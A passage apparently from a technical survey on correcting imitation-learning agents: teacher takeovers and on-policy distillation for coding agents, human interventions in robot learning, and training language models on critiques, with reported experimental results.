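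| Success falls over several rounds as the teacher's share of control shrinks | Test the policy from every round, and ignore a single dip | The labels are getting worse, or the new states are too hard for the learner |
| The learner agrees with almost every label but still fails | Look at the few labels it disagrees with | One decisive mistake is lost among many labels that make the best of it |

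## Correcting language-model agents during long tasks

Covariate shift affects a language-model agent through both the code it changes and its own words. Suppose the online shop's agent wrongly writes that the fault is in the printing file and then adds a line there. Deleting the line restores the code, but the mistaken diagnosis stays in the history, which the agent reads before every action, and may continue to mislead it.

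Researchers have tried several ways to correct such agents. In all the language-model experiments below, the teacher was another model, usually a stronger one, and the learners were small.

### Letting a stronger model finish the task

Lauffer and colleagues call their takeovers *on-policy expert corrections*. The method works as follows:

1. The learner starts the task and keeps control until a randomly chosen turn between 0 and 30. A turn is one step of the attempt.
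2. A program rewrites the history in the format the teacher is used to. The teacher gets no hint that another model produced it.
3. The teacher finishes the task.
4. The researchers keep the attempt only if the final patch passes all the tests.
5. The learner trains on the teacher's turns only. Its own turns serve as context.

Unlike DAgger's teacher, this teacher carries out its actions, so the tests can filter out failures. But the method loses DAgger's theoretical guarantee, because the states after the takeover result from the teacher's actions rather than the learner's.

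Lauffer and colleagues tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source projects, using learners with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Compared with training on full demonstrations, the method raised success rates by a relative 14% for the smaller learner and 13% for the larger one. Training the larger learner on a mixture of 961 takeovers and 961 demonstrations gave a success rate of 39.0%, which was 4.6 percentage points (23 bugs) higher than training it on 2,000 demonstrations. Chance could explain part of that gap, but the same mixture also beat 3,000 demonstrations, which reached 36.0%.

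The best version of the larger learner solved 40.0% of the bugs. It trained on 4,961 attempts, only 961 of them takeovers, so the method supplemented demonstrations rather than replacing them. The smaller learner trained on 8,943 attempts. On the training problems, the larger learner passed the tests in 36% of its own attempts. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet took over partway, 62.3% of attempts passed, so the learner's early mistakes were often repairable.

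Some attempts passed the tests but were still harmful to learn from. On easy problems, an agent can read the same file repeatedly and still find the fix. The researchers removed any attempt that repeated an identical action three times in a row or made at least 20 file reads in a row. This excluded 8.5% of the smaller learner's data and 3.6% of the larger learner's. When they left those attempts in, the larger learner's success rate was 36.4% instead of 40.0%. The smaller learner's success rate on a related set of bugs was 11% instead of 17%, below its 13.3% before this training.

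The learner's own turns were already excluded from training, so the harm presumably came from teachers repeating themselves, perhaps because they continued a pattern the learner had started. Including the learner's turns in training made no difference to the smaller learner but lowered the larger one's score to 31.8%, almost exactly its starting score.

The timing of the takeover seemed to matter less. In a smaller test, the success rate was 32.6% for takeovers at turns 16 to 30 and 31.0% for takeovers in the first seven turns, a difference of only eight bugs.

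### Labelling every turn

Li and colleagues adapted DAgger more directly. Control switched at random between the student and the teacher from turn to turn, and the teacher labeled every state. Training ran for five rounds of 512 tasks each. The teacher took every turn in the first round, 80% of turns in the second and 60% in the last three. The researchers discarded attempts that ended without a valid patch but kept those whose patch failed the tests.

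They compared this with *on-policy distillation*, in which the learner attempts the task alone and a teacher model then grades every *token* it wrote. A token is a word or part of a word. In the version they used, the grade is

log( teacher's probability for the token / learner's probability for the token )

Suppose the learner gave a probability of 0.5 to the token that names the printing file, and the teacher would have given it 0.05. The grade is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, and training makes the learner less likely to write that token there. If the probabilities were swapped, the grade would be about +2.3 and the token would become more likely. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to a chess teacher who grades each of a student's moves from "blunder" to "brilliant". In DAgger, the teacher would instead tell the student which move to play.

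The learners had 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter model specialised in code. The table shows the share of bugs solved on SWE-bench Verified, leaving out 34 that the researchers couldn't set up.

| Training method | 4-billion learner | 8-billion learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Demonstrations that passed the tests | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
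| Learner starts, teacher finishes and labels every state | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Control alternates at random, teacher labels every state | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The turn-by-turn method beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points, or about 17 bugs each time. It beat the version in which the teacher finishes the task by 2.8 and 2.5 points. The second comparison suggests that frequent switches of control are at least as good as a single takeover when the teacher is a model. It doesn't show that DAgger is better than Lauffer and colleagues' method, because in both versions the teacher labelled the learner's turns and the researchers didn't require the patches to pass the tests.

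Having more training data doesn't seem to fully explain the turn-by-turn method's advantage over demonstrations. The turn-by-turn method could draw on up to 2,560 attempts, while only 684 demonstrations passed the tests. But when Li and colleagues compared the methods with equal amounts of training data on 100 of the bugs, the smaller learner reached 26% with the turn-by-turn method and never more than 20% with demonstrations.

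They also measured how far the learner's predictions differed from the teacher's in states the learner had reached alone. With demonstrations, this gap fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With either form of mixed control, it stayed near 0.10. One would expect this if demonstrations leave some covariate shift that mixed control removes.

On-policy distillation had a different problem. It started slowly because a weak learner's early attempts often fail, and the teacher spends much of its effort grading these failures.

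A more capable teacher doesn't necessarily help. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared four teachers for a learner with 1.7 billion parameters, and the highest-scoring one taught it least effectively. How well a teacher taught depended more on whether its grades distinguished the learner's correct attempts from its incorrect ones. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* adds that the teacher and learner need compatible ways of thinking, and that the teacher must have abilities the learner hasn't already met in training. In *SWE-growth* (2026), which trains software agents, the learner solved 31.1% of tasks when taught by the best-scoring teacher and 31.7% when taught by the default one. That gap is too small to show that the stronger teacher did harm, but its extra ability clearly didn't help much.

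### Waiting until the attempt is over

DAgger needs a label for every step, but the teacher may not be able to judge a step until the attempt is over. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, make this their main objection to DAgger for language-model agents. They add that DAgger treats the teacher's labels as correct even though the teacher may be mistaken.

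In their method, the learner finishes its attempt first. The teacher then reads the whole attempt alongside the correct answer, finds the earliest error and replaces that step. The learner continues from there. If it fails again, the teacher corrects the next error, up to five times. The researchers keep the attempt only if the learner eventually succeeds, which also helps check the corrections.

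In one example, the learner has to find an angle in a figure where two sides of a triangle are equal. It correctly infers that the triangle has two equal angles but picks the wrong pair, so it gives one angle as 135° instead of 22.5°. The teacher corrects that step, and the learner solves the rest of the problem unaided. Most tasks that needed help needed only one correction.

After training on these attempts, the learner moves on to *reinforcement learning*, in which it tries things out and receives rewards. It starts each attempt just before its original error, so it doesn't repeat the steps it already got right. A correct final answer earns the largest reward. If the answer is wrong, the learner still gets 0.5 for taking the step the teacher recommended, or 0.1 for a valid step that avoids the old mistake.

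The teacher had 72 billion parameters and the learner had 7 billion. Across eight sets of mathematics and factual questions, the learner averaged 43.0 after behaviour cloning, 46.1 after training on corrected attempts and 52.3 after reinforcement learning, compared with 51.1 for the teacher. The learner's own trial and error therefore produced most of the improvement, though the corrections helped by showing where to start. When the learner had to start from the beginning of each task instead, its final average was 48.4.

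Lyu and colleagues didn't test DAgger, so their objection has only indirect support. On four sets of harder web-search questions, an 8-billion-parameter learner averaged 24.2 with on-policy distillation and 25.4 with corrected attempts, a small difference between methods that also used different teachers. Reinforcement learning in which the teacher judged every step is a more relevant comparison. It averaged 25.5, compared with 30.5 for the full method with corrections, but the two differed in both where the learner started and how the teacher judged it.

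Some other evidence suggests that labels get worse when the learner strays from the teacher's path. In a simple navigation task, *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) found that the teacher's guidance was reliable near that path but noisier further away. *Dense Is Not Enough* (2026) tests whether guidance at a given decision improves what the learner does afterwards, and concentrates training on the decisions where it does. This worked better than plain on-policy distillation on several sets of long tasks.

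Results from Li and colleagues count against this objection. They labelled every step of attempts that could last 100 turns, and kept the labels even from attempts that failed the tests. If early verdicts were usually misleading, their method should have done badly, but it did better than every alternative they tried. Lyu and colleagues limited their learners to eight steps, so the objection has been tested less on long tasks, where it should matter most.

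But in the original DAgger, the learner eventually controls the whole attempt, and the teacher may have to label dozens of turns in a row that follow from a mistaken plan. Neither paper tested this, the hardest case. In Li and colleagues' design, the teacher carried out at least 60% of its own labels on average, so it was seldom far from states it could handle. For now, the results support labelling every turn when the teacher is a capable model that takes many of the turns itself, but they don't show that its labels would be as useful on attempts the learner made alone.

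Waiting for the outcome can also fail, because the outcome can be a poor guide. One of Lyu and colleagues' questions asked which award the performer of "Smoke on the Water" had earned. The learner found that members of Deep Purple had won an Ivor Novello Award. The answer key listed the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame, so the teacher marked a reasonable answer as an error and told the learner to look up the Hall of Fame. The learner then gave the expected answer, so the correction counted as validated. The repetitive attempts that passed Lauffer and colleagues' tests show the same problem.

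### Contrasting the teacher's action with the learner's

Behaviour cloning shows the learner what to do but not which of its own behaviours to avoid. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) adds this information without needing anything from the teacher beyond the original demonstrations.

At each state in a demonstration, the current learner proposes four actions. A program discards any that match the teacher's and picks the most probable of the rest as the likely mistake. In a demonstration of the shop's bug fix, the teacher opens the storage file and the learner would probably have opened the printing file. The learner trains on the pair with this loss:

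−log σ( k × [ log( π(a⁺|s) / π(a⁻|s) ) − log( π₀(a⁺|s) / π₀(a⁻|s) ) ] )

Here a⁺ is the teacher's action, a⁻ is the learner's likely mistake, π is the learner's current policy and π₀ is its policy before this stage. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and k sets the strength of the effect. If the learner's probability for the storage file rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and its probability for the printing file falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the ratio of the first to the second rises fivefold and the loss falls. The learner also keeps training on the demonstrations, which stops it from forgetting how to write valid actions.

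One test was τ-bench retail, where an agent handles requests from simulated customers. A learner with 9 billion parameters succeeded in 21.7% of tasks after ordinary training on demonstrations and 41.4% with Agentic-DPO. Agentic-DPO also rewrites the demonstrations in several formats, but that alone raised success only to 23.8%, so most of the gain came from the contrast. Reinforcement learning reached 40.0%, which is about the same given the variation between runs. However, each of its training steps took 13.6 times as long as in ordinary training, compared with 1.6 times for Agentic-DPO.

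On StableToolBench, a test of tool use, the rewriting mattered more. It raised a 2-billion-parameter learner's score from 57.1% to 83.4%, and the contrast added another 7.5 points.

Chen and Yuille acknowledge that their method covers only states in the teacher's demonstrations. The shop's agent would learn not to open the printing file, but not what to do after opening it. The method also treats any proposal that differs from the teacher's action as a mistake. If two tests can run in either order, it will train the learner to avoid an order that works.

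### From model teachers to people

The best learner in these software experiments solved 40.0% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. DataNorth's *Claude Opus 5 by Anthropic* lists a score of 96.0% for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. An agent that good probably makes fewer and subtler mistakes than a small learner that gets lost in a file, so the gains reported here may not apply to it. A teacher might also find those mistakes harder to recognise.

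Some of the methods are impractical for human teachers, whatever the learner. On-policy distillation can't use human teachers because nobody can state the probability they would have given to every word in an attempt. People could label every turn, but at 20 turns per attempt and two minutes per label, Li and colleagues' five rounds would take them about 1,700 hours.

Agentic-DPO is easier to adopt because a team that already has human demonstrations needs no further work from the demonstrators. Having someone check a sample of the supposed mistakes would still be sensible, since people often solve the same problem in different ways.

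People can also read the whole attempt and correct the first error, as in Lyu and colleagues' procedure. They have to read everything but write only one action, and they can then let the agent continue and check whether the correction was enough. That check matters because human corrections are unreliable. In *Q-OIL*, many corrections were no better than the robot's own action, and this was true for all eight participants and all three tasks.

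Takeovers transfer most directly from model teachers to human ones. Lauffer and colleagues suggest using human experts in place of the stronger model, and when a developer finishes the agent's task, tests can check the resulting patch in the same way. The filter for repetitive attempts and the rule of training only on the teacher's turns would also work unchanged.

However, the model teachers wrote out their reasoning at each turn, while a developer usually just types commands. If the developer switches from the printing file to the storage file without explanation, the history still contains the agent's claim that the fault is in the printing file, with nothing to contradict it. The developer should add a short note, such as "the dates are already wrong when the shop saves them", to give the learner a reason for the change.

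## Taking over while the learner is working

In the experiments above, a stronger model usually took over from a language-model agent at a random moment. But a person has to notice that something is wrong, judge whether it is worth stepping in, and later decide when to hand back control, unless they leave these decisions to the learner.

### Starting and ending a takeover

HG-DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues designed for human teachers, leaves every decision to the person:

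1. The learner trains on demonstrations by behaviour cloning.
2. It attempts the task while the person watches.
3. When the person thinks the learner has got into an unsafe situation, they take control and steer back to safety.
4. They then return control to the learner, which carries on.
5. The developer adds the person's actions during takeovers to the data, leaves out the learner's own actions, and retrains the learner on everything.
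6. The developer repeats steps 2 to 5.

In Kelly and colleagues' driving experiment, the person took over by turning the steering wheel and gave control back by pressing a button. In simulation, the learner needed fewer labels than with DAgger or cloning to stay on the road and avoid obstacles, and its results varied less from round to round. The researchers warn that the method doesn't suit tasks in which people can't recognise danger and react quickly. A driver can usually do both, but someone watching a coding agent edit several files a minute may not be able to.

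They also recorded how unsure the learner was at each takeover. The learner was a group of neural networks, and its *doubt* was how much the networks' proposed actions differed. They averaged the doubt over the last quarter of takeovers and expected the trained learner to perform poorly when its doubt was above that average.

A learner can use similar estimates to ask for help. In ThriftyDAgger, an algorithm by Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, the learner hands control to a person when a state seems unlike its training data or when it estimates that it is likely to fail. The developer limits how much help it may request.

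*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) instead gives a robot a memory of its training data. Each entry pairs what the cameras showed at one moment with the 40 actions that followed. Five times a second, the system finds the entries that look most like the current scene and compares their actions with those the robot is about to take. If the match is poor twice in a row, the operator gets control. While the operator steers, the robot keeps proposing actions without carrying them out, and it regains control after two good matches in a row.

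The standard for a good match comes from six demonstrations that the robot didn't train on. While the robot is in control, a match fails if its score would be among the worst 5% in those demonstrations, and the cutoff rises to the worst 30% while the operator is in control. The stricter standard makes it less likely that control will return to the operator right after the robot regains it.

Tang and Zhi tested how their system switches control between the robot and the operator by moving a box 5 cm so that the robot's grasp failed. The system called the operator and returned control at the right time in all ten attempts, and it did not interrupt any of ten normal attempts. Two earlier methods interrupted eight or nine of the ten. The test covered only one task and one kind of disturbance, so the system may be less reliable elsewhere.

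### What a few minutes of takeovers can add

When a person takes over, the learner can infer that its own recent actions were probably bad and that the person's actions are probably better. HG-DAgger and AutoIntervene use only the person's actions, which the learner copies.

Tang and Zhi compared this with collecting more demonstrations. They first trained a two-armed robot on 30 demonstrations of each of seven tasks, such as folding a towel or packing a box. The researchers then added either ten more demonstrations or the takeovers from ten successful attempts, collected in two rounds with retraining in between. They tested each policy 25 times per task.

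| Data added to the first 30 demonstrations | Extra time in control, per task | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 seconds | 30.9% |
| Ten more demonstrations | 466 seconds | 56.0% |
| Takeovers that the operator started and ended | 180 seconds | 68.6% |
| Takeovers that AutoIntervene started and ended | 123 seconds | 80.0% |

AutoIntervene raised success by 49.1 percentage points and needed 74% less extra control time than the ten demonstrations, but the saving in total human time is probably much smaller. A demonstration took about 47 seconds. If the robot's attempts took about as long and someone had to stand ready throughout, ten attempts would occupy that person for about as long as ten demonstrations. The researchers also kept takeovers only from successful attempts, so any failed ones would add to the total. The method is still worthwhile because it improves performance for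 roughly the same human time.

Tang and Zhi think the operator's own takeovers worked less well because people keep control for too long, which fills the data with steps the robot could already do. This is plausible, but the operator's takeovers gave slightly better results on two of the seven tasks. The comparison also used one set of takeovers per task, so another operator might have done better or worse.

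*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also specifies what the operator does after taking over. The operator first backs up to a position the robot knows from its demonstrations, then completes the current part of the task. The attempt ends there, even if other parts remain, because those parts would start from a situation the robot didn't reach alone. With the online shop's agent, a developer would first delete the line that shifts the dates and close the printing file, then open the storage file and correct the fault.

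Backing up is useful because it is often easier to learn than repairing a half-failed attempt. To retry hanging a shirt, a robot can hold the hanger almost anywhere above it, but getting the collar onto the hanger takes precision. If each try has an independent 60% chance of success and the robot can always back up, it will succeed within three tries 94% of the time. Ordinary demonstrations seldom teach robots to back up. Hu and colleagues examined 1% of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, and found a recovery in only 3.7% of the recordings they examined.

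With five hours of data, Hu and colleagues' robot hung up a shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. Other groups had reported 75% with 89 hours of demonstrations and about 64% with 116 hours on similar tasks. Those groups used different robots and policies, so the comparison within the team's own laboratory is more reliable. In that comparison, the method was at least twice as data-efficient as full demonstrations and also beat HG-DAgger. The hours of data exclude attempts that the robot completed without help, although someone had to watch those too.

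In a simulated assembly task, ending the attempt after each takeover gave better results than letting it continue. Stopping early has a drawback for coding agents, because tests can check a finished patch but usually not half of one, and Lauffer and colleagues relied on such tests to remove bad takeovers. A developer who ends the attempt early needs another way to check the correction, such as a test for the part they have just fixed.

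### Diminishing returns

In *PreferenceFlow*, Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the benefit of takeovers shrinks. Their robot had to insert four kinds of plug, including USB and Ethernet, and had already trained on 50 demonstrations of each task. They then collected up to 50 further attempts per task in which a person took over for a total of about two to five seconds.

Their method keeps the robot's policy fixed and trains a second network to score actions. For each takeover, the method generates the actions the policy would have taken from the same starting state, and the network learns to score the person's actions above them. When the robot later works alone, this score nudges its actions towards the kind people preferred.

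| Attempts with takeovers, per task | Average success | Share of remaining failures removed by the last ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.0% | |
| 10 | 78.5% | 31% |
| 20 | 83.5% | 23% |
| 30 | 87.0% | 21% |
| 40 | 89.0% | 15% |
| 50 | 90.5% | 14% |

Each success rate comes from 200 trials, so the last two gains are four and three extra successes and could be due to chance. The slowdown is clear, though. One likely reason is that early takeovers correct the most common mistakes, and later ones increasingly correct the same mistakes again. A team could collect ten attempts at a time and stop when the gain no longer justifies the effort.

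The nudges also need limits. Tang and colleagues penalised the scoring network for nudging too hard in general, and for nudging at all when the robot's actions were already close to demonstrated ones. At the same guidance strength, success fell to 15% without the first penalty and to 5% without the second.

### When copying takeovers doesn't help

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, had much less success with copying. They used OpenVLA, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. After training on demonstrations, it succeeded in 40.5% of trials across four simulated tasks. They then collected 50 attempts per task in which a person could take over, and trained the model further by behaviour cloning, after which it succeeded in 39.0%. Giving extra weight to the takeovers made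 little difference (39.5%).

Cloning also made the robot worse at what it had already learned. The researchers changed the position, background or texture in three of the tasks and collected 20 new attempts for each. Cloning raised success in the changed scenes from 21.3% to 22.7%, but lowered it in the original scenes from 39.3% to 30.7%.

Their alternative, *action preference optimization*, uses both pieces of information in a takeover. It marks the ten steps before each takeover as undesirable and all other steps as desirable. Training makes the desirable actions more likely than under the earlier policy and the undesirable ones less likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from that policy. The method also focuses on desirable actions that the robot still predicts badly and undesirable ones that it is still close to repeating. Success rose to 48% on the four tasks, to 28.0% in the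 changed scenes and to 45.3% in the original ones.

Tang and colleagues, by contrast, found that simple copying raised success from 69% to 84.5%, possibly because they copied only what the person did. Xia and colleagues describe their cloning method as training on whole attempts, which would include the robot's own steps and perhaps the mistakes that led to the takeover. Lauffer and colleagues saw similar harm when they trained their larger language model on its own turns as well as the teacher's. The Tang and Xia studies also used different robots, tasks and operators, which could also explain their different results. Training once with the learner's steps and once without them would be an easy way to test whether those steps cause the harm.

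Marking exactly ten steps as bad is crude. Xia and colleagues used 20 actions per second for demonstrations on their real robot, and at that rate ten steps last half a second. If the person takes two seconds to react, the original mistake falls outside this window and counts as desirable.

### When people step in, and how well

*Q-OIL* studied the timing and quality of takeovers directly. Eight people familiar with steering robots each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks, for 24 runs in all. The study also trained a strong policy for each task and used it to estimate how good every state and action was.

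The robot's individual actions were about as good when people intervened as when they didn't. People tended to take over after the robot's prospects had stopped improving or were getting worse. According to the paper, participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers had told them to do this, those instructions would partly explain the result.

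In data that the researchers had held back, a rule based on recent progress identified 61% of the moments when people intervened, while a rule based on the quality of single actions identified 45%. But only 17.5% of the progress rule's alarms were correct, about twice the rate for random guessing. The progress rule describes when people tend to act and can't predict what a particular person will do next.

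Many takeover actions were no better than the robot's own. After an average takeover action, the robot needed about 3.2 times as many steps to reach the goal as after the best action available. The figure for demonstrations was 1.9, and takeovers were worse than demonstrations for every participant. A takeover often starts in an awkward position that the person didn't choose, which may account for some of the difference.

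About 30% of takeovers also left the robot further from its goal. Some of these may have been sensible. An operator who backs the robot up, as Hu and colleagues recommend, deliberately moves it away from the goal, and the *Q-OIL* measure counts this as negative progress. The measure reflects how quickly an expert could finish from each position, but a partly trained robot may do better from a position that is further away but familiar.

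People also solved the tasks differently from the robot, for instance by grasping an object from the other side. Training the robot to copy them can therefore cause the same problems as mixing demonstrators with different styles.

A robot's past performance affects when people correct it. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 60 people watched a robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes and pushed it towards the right hole when they saw fit. The researchers told them the robot was learning from their corrections, but it followed a fixed plan that would have succeeded in 75% of trials for half the participants and 25% for the other half.

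People corrected the good robot earlier than the poor one. When its movements were direct or made its destination obvious, they stepped in with about 15% of its path remaining, compared with about 4% for the poor robot. They also corrected the good robot in 9.8% of the trials in which it would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% for the poor one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a good robot and react to any sign of a mistake, whereas they wait to correct a poor robot until it is clearly failing.

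They also report that people missed 11.3% of the poor robot's failures and 2.8% of the good robot's, but these figures conflict with others in the paper. The poor robot was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 trials. Missing 11.3% of these would mean that about 5 of the 21 uncorrected trials were failures, or 26%, but the paper gives that share as 4.1%. The figures fit if the labels for the two robots are swapped, which would mean people missed a larger share of the good robot's failures, as the researchers had predicted. Until someone rechecks the data, it is safer to conclude only that people miss some failures by both kinds of robot.

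### Learning from imperfect takeovers

If takeovers are often poor, a learner shouldn't treat them as perfect examples. The *Q-OIL* method uses them mainly as hints about what to try. The robot learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward for completing the task and a small bonus for each step of a takeover. It also learns to copy the person's actions, but copying is given only a small weight. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus matters less and the task reward increasingly determines what the robot does.

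The bonus must not spread to the steps before the takeover. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that come later, so a mistake that led to a takeover would get credit for the bonus, and the robot could learn to make such mistakes. To prevent this, the method keeps two estimates of future reward. The one that guides the robot's choices includes the bonus for the current step but takes the value of later steps from the other estimate, which has no bonus.

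They tested the method on a two-armed robot that had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. The robot succeeded in half of 30 trials after 17 takeovers. Without the bonus, the same method never completed the task, even after 36 takeovers. But HG-DAgger was competitive in simulations where the takeovers were perfect, so the bonus seems to matter most when people's corrections are flawed. The method also needs a reliable signal that the task is complete, unlike those of Xia and colleagues and Tang and colleagues.

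Even a skilful takeover can come too late. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle that drifts off its path. If the person takes over just before it hits a tree, their actions show the learner how to avoid the tree but not how to stay on the path.

They measured the effect with a simulated humanoid and a computed teacher. With equal amounts of data, the learner earned an average reward of 4,165 when takeovers came early and 3,343 when they came late. Its attempts also ended prematurely about three times as often with late takeovers. Lauffer and colleagues found no such penalty when a stronger model took over late from a coding agent. Delay probably matters most when mistakes are hard to undo, since a humanoid that has lost its balance may be unable to recover, while code is easy to restore.

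Zhu and colleagues address this problem by asking the person to rate how late each takeover was, from 1 to 4. A 1 means the learner had made only a minor mistake, and a 4 means it had already crashed or the person couldn't prevent a crash. The learner then compares stretches of driving. If a person who was tolerating large errors still took over, the stretch before the takeover was probably worse than one that a stricter person let pass. The learner uses many such comparisons to estimate how bad each action was, including actions taken well before the takeover.

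People supplied the takeovers and ratings in three simple driving simulations. On a busy highway, the learner crashed or left the road in 34% of tests and travelled 928 units, compared with 85% and 510 units for HG-DAgger. When the researchers replaced the ratings with the delay they had asked people to aim for, the learner travelled 706 units. This suggests that the ratings are worth collecting, but the highway data included more than 2,200 takeovers, far more than most teams could gather. At a junction, the method reduced crashes slightly but didn't improve the completion rate.

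### What a learner can infer when nobody steps in

The same study shows the danger of treating a lack of intervention as approval. Zhu and colleagues tested an earlier method that penalises what the learner did shortly before each takeover and treats other unassisted driving as good. In every highway test, this learner crashed or left the road, after an average of only 130 units. Zhu and colleagues blame late takeovers, because the drivers had let some mistakes continue for a while and the method counted those mistakes as good driving.

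Silence can still be informative if the learner has a realistic model of when people act. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, propose this one:

P(takeover) = Φ( Q_person − Q_robot − c )

Q_person is how well things would turn out if the person took the action they have in mind. Q_robot is how well the person expects things to turn out if the robot stays in control, and c is the effort of stepping in. The function Φ converts the result into a probability. A result of 0 gives 0.5, 1 gives 0.84 and −1 gives 0.16. The full model averages over the actions the person might have in mind.

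Suppose a robot's next action is equally likely to be good or bad, and the person can tell which it will be. The person could do 2 points better than a bad action, but no better than a good one.

| | Stepping in is easy (c = 1) | Stepping in is hard (c = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a takeover before a bad action | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Chance of a takeover before a good action | 0.16 | 0.001 |
| Probability that the action was good, if the person does nothing | 0.84 | 0.54 |
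| Probability that the action was bad, if the person takes over | 0.84 | 0.99 |

When stepping in is hard, a takeover is strong evidence that the robot made a mistake, but the absence of one is almost no evidence that it acted well. Making the control easier to use weakens the first kind of evidence and strengthens the second. The example also assumes that the person is watching and predicts the robot's actions correctly. If they expect a good action and the robot takes a bad one, their failure to step in reflects what they expected, not the quality of the action.

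*MILE* trains two networks together, one for the robot's policy and one for what the person expects the robot to do. Both have to account for the moments when the person did nothing as well as the takeovers. When a real robot had to fit a block through a hole, *MILE* reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts, while the imitation methods that Korkmaz and Bıyık compared it with improved little. In a study with ten people, the model predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network or a rule that always predicts no takeover.

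The simulation results also favour the method, but they are weaker evidence because the simulated people stepped in according to the same formula that the learner assumed. Korkmaz and Bıyık also acknowledge that the formula depends only on the present state. If people respond to a lack of progress over time, as the *Q-OIL* results suggest, the formula leaves out much of what prompts them to step in.

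Coding agents add a difficulty because users often don't watch them work. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, users objected about ten times as often as they interrupted, so silence during the work often didn't mean approval. For these agents, it makes sense to treat an uninterrupted step as unlabelled unless there is evidence that the user looked at it, such as an explicit approval.

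### Spotting late, needless and missing takeovers

If the person takes over late, the learner gets better at recovering from mistakes but keeps making them. The same early mistake continues to lead to takeovers, and some attempts fail even after the person steps in. To measure the delay, the person can watch a sample of recordings in slow motion and mark where each attempt first went wrong. If the mistake usually comes before the steps that the training method marks as bad, the developer should mark a longer stretch or ask for delay ratings. Letting the learner alert the person may also help if its alerts are reliable.

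A takeover was probably needless if the learner would have succeeded anyway. With a coding agent or a simulated robot, the developer can easily check this by saving the state at each takeover, letting a copy of the learner continue from there several times, and counting how often it succeeds. With a real robot, someone can recreate a few of the situations that are safe to repeat. Wang and colleagues argue that needless corrections do less harm than missed ones, because a needless correction still shows the learner how to do the task. This holds only if the person's actions are good. If the training method also marks the preceding steps as bad, a needless takeover will teach the learner to avoid something that worked.

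Missed takeovers don't appear in the takeover data, so someone has to look for them among the uninterrupted attempts. A second person can review a random sample of these, including some successful ones. Researchers can also plant failures, as Wang and colleagues did, and count how many the supervisor catches. If the supervisor catches all of 30 planted failures, their true miss rate under those conditions is probably below 10%. The planted failures should be harmless and spread over the whole session, since attention may change as people tire or come to trust the learner.

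A person may take over less often because the learner has improved, because they have become more tolerant, or because they have stopped paying attention. To tell these apart, the developer should test the learner without help after every round. If takeovers fall while the learner's success rate on these tests stays the same, the change is probably in the person.

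## Training a model on critiques

A demonstration or a takeover gives the learner actions to copy, but a critique doesn't. Suppose a developer tells the online shop's agent that the shop stores dates wrong and that the agent should look at where the shop saves an order. The comment contains no patch or command. If the agent trained on it as it would on a demonstration, it would presumably just learn to write comments. For the critique to change how the agent fixes bugs, a training method has to connect it to the agent's actions.

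### Learning from the revised answer

The simplest method has a model rewrite the answer with the critique in view. The learner then trains to give the better answer when it sees only the original request. Scheurer and colleagues introduced this in 2023, in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*:

1. A model summarises a Reddit post.
2. A person describes the summary's most important shortcoming in their own words.
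3. A model reads the post, the summary and the comment, and writes five revised summaries.
4. A model picks the revision that best deals with the comment.
5. The learner trains to produce that revision from the post alone.

People wrote comments on 5,000 summaries. After training on revisions based on these comments, the learner's summaries beat human-written ones in 31.3% of comparisons, compared with 28.9% after training on human-written summaries and 27.3% after training on the model's unrevised summaries. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the differences could be chance and give little reason to prefer critiques to demonstrations. Critiques worked better combined with pairwise preferences. When a second model, trained on people's preferences, picked the best of 64 summaries by the learner, the win rate rose to 50.8%.

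Human evaluators judged that only 57% of the chosen revisions addressed the main point of the comment, so many training examples still had the fault the person had complained about. A model that tried to improve the summary without seeing the comment fixed that fault 31% of the time.

Choosing the better revision is also hard. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers and had models revise them with and without a comment. When only the revision made with the comment fixed the error, they asked a stronger model to judge which revision was better. It chose the corrected answer in 81% of cases when a small model had written the revisions, but in only 55% when a large model had. The judge seemed to favour improvements in style. A developer who filters revisions this way will discard many that acted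 on the critique, so it is safer to give the judge the comment, as the 2023 method does.

### Reinforcement learning from text feedback

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, add rewards to this idea. Their method, published in February 2026, uses two turns:

1. The learner reads a question, x₀, and writes a first answer, y₀, which earns a reward.
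2. A critic writes a critique of that answer.
3. The learner reads a longer prompt, x₁, which contains the question, its first answer and the critique. It writes a second answer, y₁, which earns its own reward.

After training there is no critic, so only the first answer counts.

Ordinary multi-turn reinforcement learning maximises the sum of the two rewards. This makes good second answers more likely in response to x₁, which always contains a critique, but it doesn't directly make the same answers more likely in response to x₀.

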